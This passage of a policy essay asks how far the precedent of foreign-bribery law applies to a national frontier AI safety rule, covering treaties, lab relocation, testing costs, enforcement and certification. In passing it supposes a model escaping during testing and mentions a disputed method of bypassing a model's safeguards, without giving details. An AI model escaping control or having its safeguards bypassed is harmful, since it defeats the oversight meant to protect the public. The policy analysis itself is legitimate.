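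Burnham's plan to put negotiations before legislation resembles the US Chamber of Commerce's position in 1977, when it asked Congress to wait for a treaty on bribery. Britain has a stronger case for waiting than the US had, because a British law alone would not cover most frontier AI development. But Britain could legislate for the work done in London without anyone's agreement, and having its own law might make it more persuasive in the negotiations.

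## How far the bribery precedent applies to a frontier AI safety rule

Congress legislated against foreign bribery first, and a treaty eventually followed. Frontier AI differs from bribery in several ways that affect whether another country could expect the same.

### Fewer home states

Thirty-three countries signed the OECD Convention. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers, and adding France would bring in Mistral. Olson's theory of small groups suggests that so few countries should find it easier to cooperate, since each would know that its cheating could end the agreement. Among the dozens of exporters in the Convention, a small country could neglect its bribery law for decades without leading others to repeal theirs.

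But each member of a small group is also harder to do without. The United States got its bribery treaty without China and then prosecuted European companies with help from European governments, but an AI agreement without China would leave out the main rival. The bribery record is little help in working out how to bring China in, because Christensen and colleagues found almost no cases against companies from outside the convention.

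The great powers also have less in common on AI than on some earlier technologies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A government might also use AI inspections to learn what a rival's best companies can do. An AI treaty would therefore probably be harder to get signed than the bribery convention, though it would be simpler to draft.

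### Whether a lab could leave

AI companies have tried to prevent regulation by threatening to move. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the threat is empty, because the president could act without Congress to stop an American lab from leaving.

The argument relies on two legal powers. Advanced AI chips fall under US export controls, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets him freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. He could use this power to stop a lab from moving its money and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

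A lab could not move abroad unnoticed either. Smugglers often move chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier lab would need to move millions. If it left them behind, it would have trouble replacing them. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* compares the roughly one million chips Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic at a single project with about 57,000 in the EU's entire public supercomputing network. The lab would also lose access to American investors and to any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

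The best objection is that a lab could move its headquarters and leave the chips where they are. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed out that a company can be based in Europe and rent American data centres. Leicht thinks Washington could easily cut off such a company, but the law is less clear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The emergency powers act also forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model. The government has a better case for stopping the weights from leaving because, as Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, they are "the actual technology item itself".

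Even if the objection is right about export law, it does not help a lab escape a safety rule. A lab that runs its models in Virginia is still working on American territory, where Congress can regulate it. And if the rule covers every model sold to Americans, a lab could avoid it only by giving up its American customers.

Labs can still make the weaker threat of building their next data centres abroad. Over several years, new chips matter more than old ones. Leicht urges American allies to attract part of the labs' operations with government contracts, tax breaks and easier building permits. Washington can probably tolerate that threat. SNC-Lavalin's threat to leave Montreal was more plausible than any frontier lab's threat to leave the United States, so on this point a safety rule should be easier to sustain than a bribery ban. However, the president holds the powers to stop a lab from leaving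 and could decline to use them.

### Cheap tests and expensive delays

A lab that tests its model for dangerous abilities can still sell it, whereas an exporter that refuses to pay a bribe may lose the whole contract. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that such testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train GPT-6. On those figures, testing would add at most 0.1 per cent to the cost of training.

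Waiting for permission to release a model could cost far more. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that labs recover much of their training costs in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 45-day suspension like the one in the FRONTIER Act would take up a quarter of it. Labs therefore have a much weaker complaint about a rule that requires tests and reports than exporters had in 1977, but their complaint about a rule that delays releases may be as strong as the exporters' was.

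### Finding a violation

Bribes tend to leave false entries in a company's accounts, which is why the FCPA's bookkeeping rules have been so useful to prosecutors. But a lab can develop AI unsafely without falsifying any records. It can train a model that helps people attack power grids, and may not know what the model can do until someone tests it.

Outsiders need the lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model or examine how the lab works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how limited the public result can be even when a lab cooperates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. A regulator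 with legal powers could demand that evidence, but would probably have to keep it secret too. Foreign governments would then have to trust the regulator's account of what it found.

Released models are much easier to check than bribery. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok needed only an account and some photographs, whereas a bribery prosecutor may need bank records from several countries. But people can disagree about what a test result means. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thought the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards could produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the same method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

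A rule on how released models behave should thus be easier to enforce than a bribery ban, provided it defines a failure clearly. A rule on how labs develop their models would be harder to enforce, and a government that wanted to shield its labs could more easily hide weak enforcement.

### Rivals that anyone can download

In a bribery case the foreign rival is a company with staff, bank accounts and often shares listed in New York. It also has to be present to win the contract. A Chinese lab that publishes its model's weights may have nothing in the United States for a court to seize, and it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

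*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open-weight models match closed ones on several commercially valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models. The United States could regulate those companies and the American cloud providers that host the models for them, but not a hospital in São Paulo that runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

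Griffith and Lee's theory is less encouraging for AI than for bribery. German exporters had reason to want their local competitors bound by anti-bribery rules because American prosecutors could already punish the exporters. A Chinese lab with no American business has nothing to fear from an American safety rule, so it has no reason to ask Beijing for a similar one. A lab that sells access to Americans has more reason to ask because it could lose those sales.

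### Harm at home

In 1977 supporters of the bribery ban had to explain why payments in Tokyo or Rome should worry Americans, whereas the danger to Americans from an AI-assisted pandemic would be obvious. In the game between two home states, the harm a rule averts at home (*h*) could be large enough to justify the rule even if no other country adopted one.

Nobody knows how much a frontier AI safety rule would benefit the country that imposes it. Suppose a rule would cost the United States $6 billion in compliance and lost sales, and would prevent a disaster costing Americans $1 trillion. If the chance of that disaster without the rule is 1 per cent, the expected benefit is $10 billion, which exceeds the cost. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the expected benefit is only $1 billion, and the rule is not worthwhile. A government that wants to shield its labs can choose the lower estimate, and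 there is no record of past disasters to prove it wrong.

Downloadable models also reduce the rule's benefit. If an American model refuses an attacker who can get the same help from a foreign one, the rule only makes the attack less convenient. The rule would do more to prevent accidents that begin with an American lab's own systems, such as a model that escapes during testing.

The bribery precedent applies with little change to harms that fall mostly on foreigners, like the Grok images in Brazil. A home state has as little reason to act on these harms as it had to act on foreign bribery, unless a scandal or foreign pressure gives it one.

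### Five years and seventeen doublings

Bribery changed little between 1977 and 1997, so the wait for a treaty allowed a great deal of it but did not make the wording of the rule obsolete. AI models change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. The table shows how many doublings would occur in the time earlier rules took to spread, if the trend lasted.

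| Rule | From American law to common rule | Years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bribery | 1977 to 1997 | 20 | 67 |
| Nuclear exports | 1978 to 1992 | 14 | 47 |
| Bank capital | 1983 to 1988 | 5 | 17 |

Seventeen doublings would multiply task length by roughly 100,000. The best public models can now complete some tasks that take a person 27 hours, so models by then could complete tasks that would take one person more than a thousand years. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be a sensible forecast, but it shows how little today's negotiators can assume about the models a treaty would cover.

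The growth rate seems fairly solid on METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The task lengths were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate an error that size would move the trend by only about four months.

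Progress on real work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work lagged the trend by a constant amount of time, a 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which means the real doubling time is longer. But even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in five years.

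Governments can negotiate faster than they did over bribery. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, the basis of modern aviation safety rules, in about a month in 1944. Enforcement is usually slower. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, also started quickly, but only 36 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations by 2012, rising to 76 per cent ten years later.

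A country that acts alone should therefore expect its own rule to provide most of the protection for years. It should also let regulators update the tests and thresholds without a new law. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part, because officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

### Equal duties for every model sold at home

The simplest answer to complaints about unfair competition is to impose the same duties on every frontier model sold in the home market, wherever its developer is based. This worked for bank capital and, after 1998, for bribery, because American authorities could reach foreign competitors.

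Such a rule would not help an American lab compete with an unregulated Chinese one in Brazil. For open-weight models, it would also have to cover the companies that host them, since regulators may be unable to reach the developer. Foreign governments may also resist the rule, as the United States and Qatar resisted the EU's supply-chain directive.

A safety rule is easier to defend if it treats foreign and domestic labs equally. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law allows restrictions needed for safety if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A testing requirement that DeepSeek and OpenAI could both meet is more likely to qualify than a ban on Chinese models.

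### A duty to negotiate, and duties that tighten

Congress could also order the president to seek an international agreement, as it did for bribery in 1988. This takes almost no effort and keeps the issue on the agenda when administrations change. But scandals and corporate lobbying may have done more than the instruction to bring about the bribery treaty. The 1983 banking law, which was backed by a threat to foreign banks, got results sooner. An instruction to negotiate is likely to achieve little without such a threat.

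A more ambitious law could impose stricter duties once rival states adopted equivalent ones. In the game between two home states, this conditional promise makes the rival better off regulating, and the first state's lab loses no sales before the rival does so.

Brewster and Dryden describe a similar pattern in trade law. The United States aggressively enforced trade rules on its own, other countries objected, and the eventual compromise was the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, which also bound the United States. Brewster and Dryden expected a less formal bargain over bribery. In both cases, other countries wanted relief from American enforcement. A safety duty that takes effect only after China acts would give China no enforcement to seek relief from, and it would protect nobody in the meantime.

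It would make more sense to impose the less burdensome duties immediately, such as testing, incident reports and protection against theft, and to delay releases for long periods only once rivals accept such delays too. The law should make those delays depend on evidence that rivals are enforcing their rules, because many parties to the OECD Convention passed the required laws and then did very little to enforce them.

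### Peer review and certified jurisdictions

The OECD uses peer review to address weak enforcement, with mixed results. The survey evidence from Vietnam is encouraging, but many parties to the convention have still reported no sanctions. Reviewers of AI regulation would also struggle to get evidence, since a government would be very unlikely to show officials from a rival country how its best lab trains models.

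Trager and colleagues propose adding a real penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if its laws met agreed minimum standards and its regulator could enforce them. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods whose supply chains used those products, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

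Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. In a similar system for AI, national regulators would still inspect their own labs, so fewer secrets would reach foreign officials. Countries too small to run a regulator could ask the international organisation to do the monitoring for them.

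Punishing a government that cheats usually hurts the country imposing the penalty, so each country waits for another to act. Under the stronger version of the proposal, members would have to write the trade restrictions into their own laws to be certified. The penalty would then apply automatically unless governments acted to stop it. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one major market left, others might follow and the system could collapse. A large country can also weaken a system without destroying it, as the United States did when it won its partial exemption from the global minimum tax.

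The import restrictions would also be difficult to enforce. Trager and colleagues recognise that software crosses borders without passing through customs. If a German carmaker used an uncertified Chinese model to design a gearbox, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) adds that capable models increasingly run on local devices, which weakens any system that depends on controlling a few central points. It also warns that armed forces are using commercial cloud services, which blurs the line between civilian and military AI. The certification plan depends on that line because it excludes military AI.

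The plan is most useful for AI services sold openly by large companies, which have customers to lose. It would do much less about models that people can download and run privately.

### Enforcers the president cannot stop

The 2025 pause showed how quickly a president can suspend a rule that only federal officials enforce. Even the SEC, which was supposed to be more independent than the Justice Department, stopped bringing cases. Canada's prosecutors resisted political pressure better in the SNC-Lavalin affair.

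American controls on AI models have little such protection. The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models went ahead without review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review. If so few officials can impose a restriction, they can probably remove it as easily.

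Congress could give the work to a private body, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. But the Cato Institute (2026) warns that Congress generally cannot give a private organisation coercive power and leave it unsupervised. A public official would probably have to supervise the body, and the president might control that official.

State attorneys general are more promising enforcers because they do not answer to the president. The FRONTIER Act would let them enforce its duties, but Congress would need to remove the provision that pauses their cases when the federal government sues.

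Congress could also let victims sue, including those abroad. France's vigilance law relies on private lawsuits, so its enforcement does not depend on the government's enthusiasm, but it has been slow.

Labs have their own reasons to want independent enforcement, since a regulator that can resist a president who wants to protect them can also resist one who wants to punish them. Rozenshtein notes that, days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have power to block dangerous models. Amodei also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".
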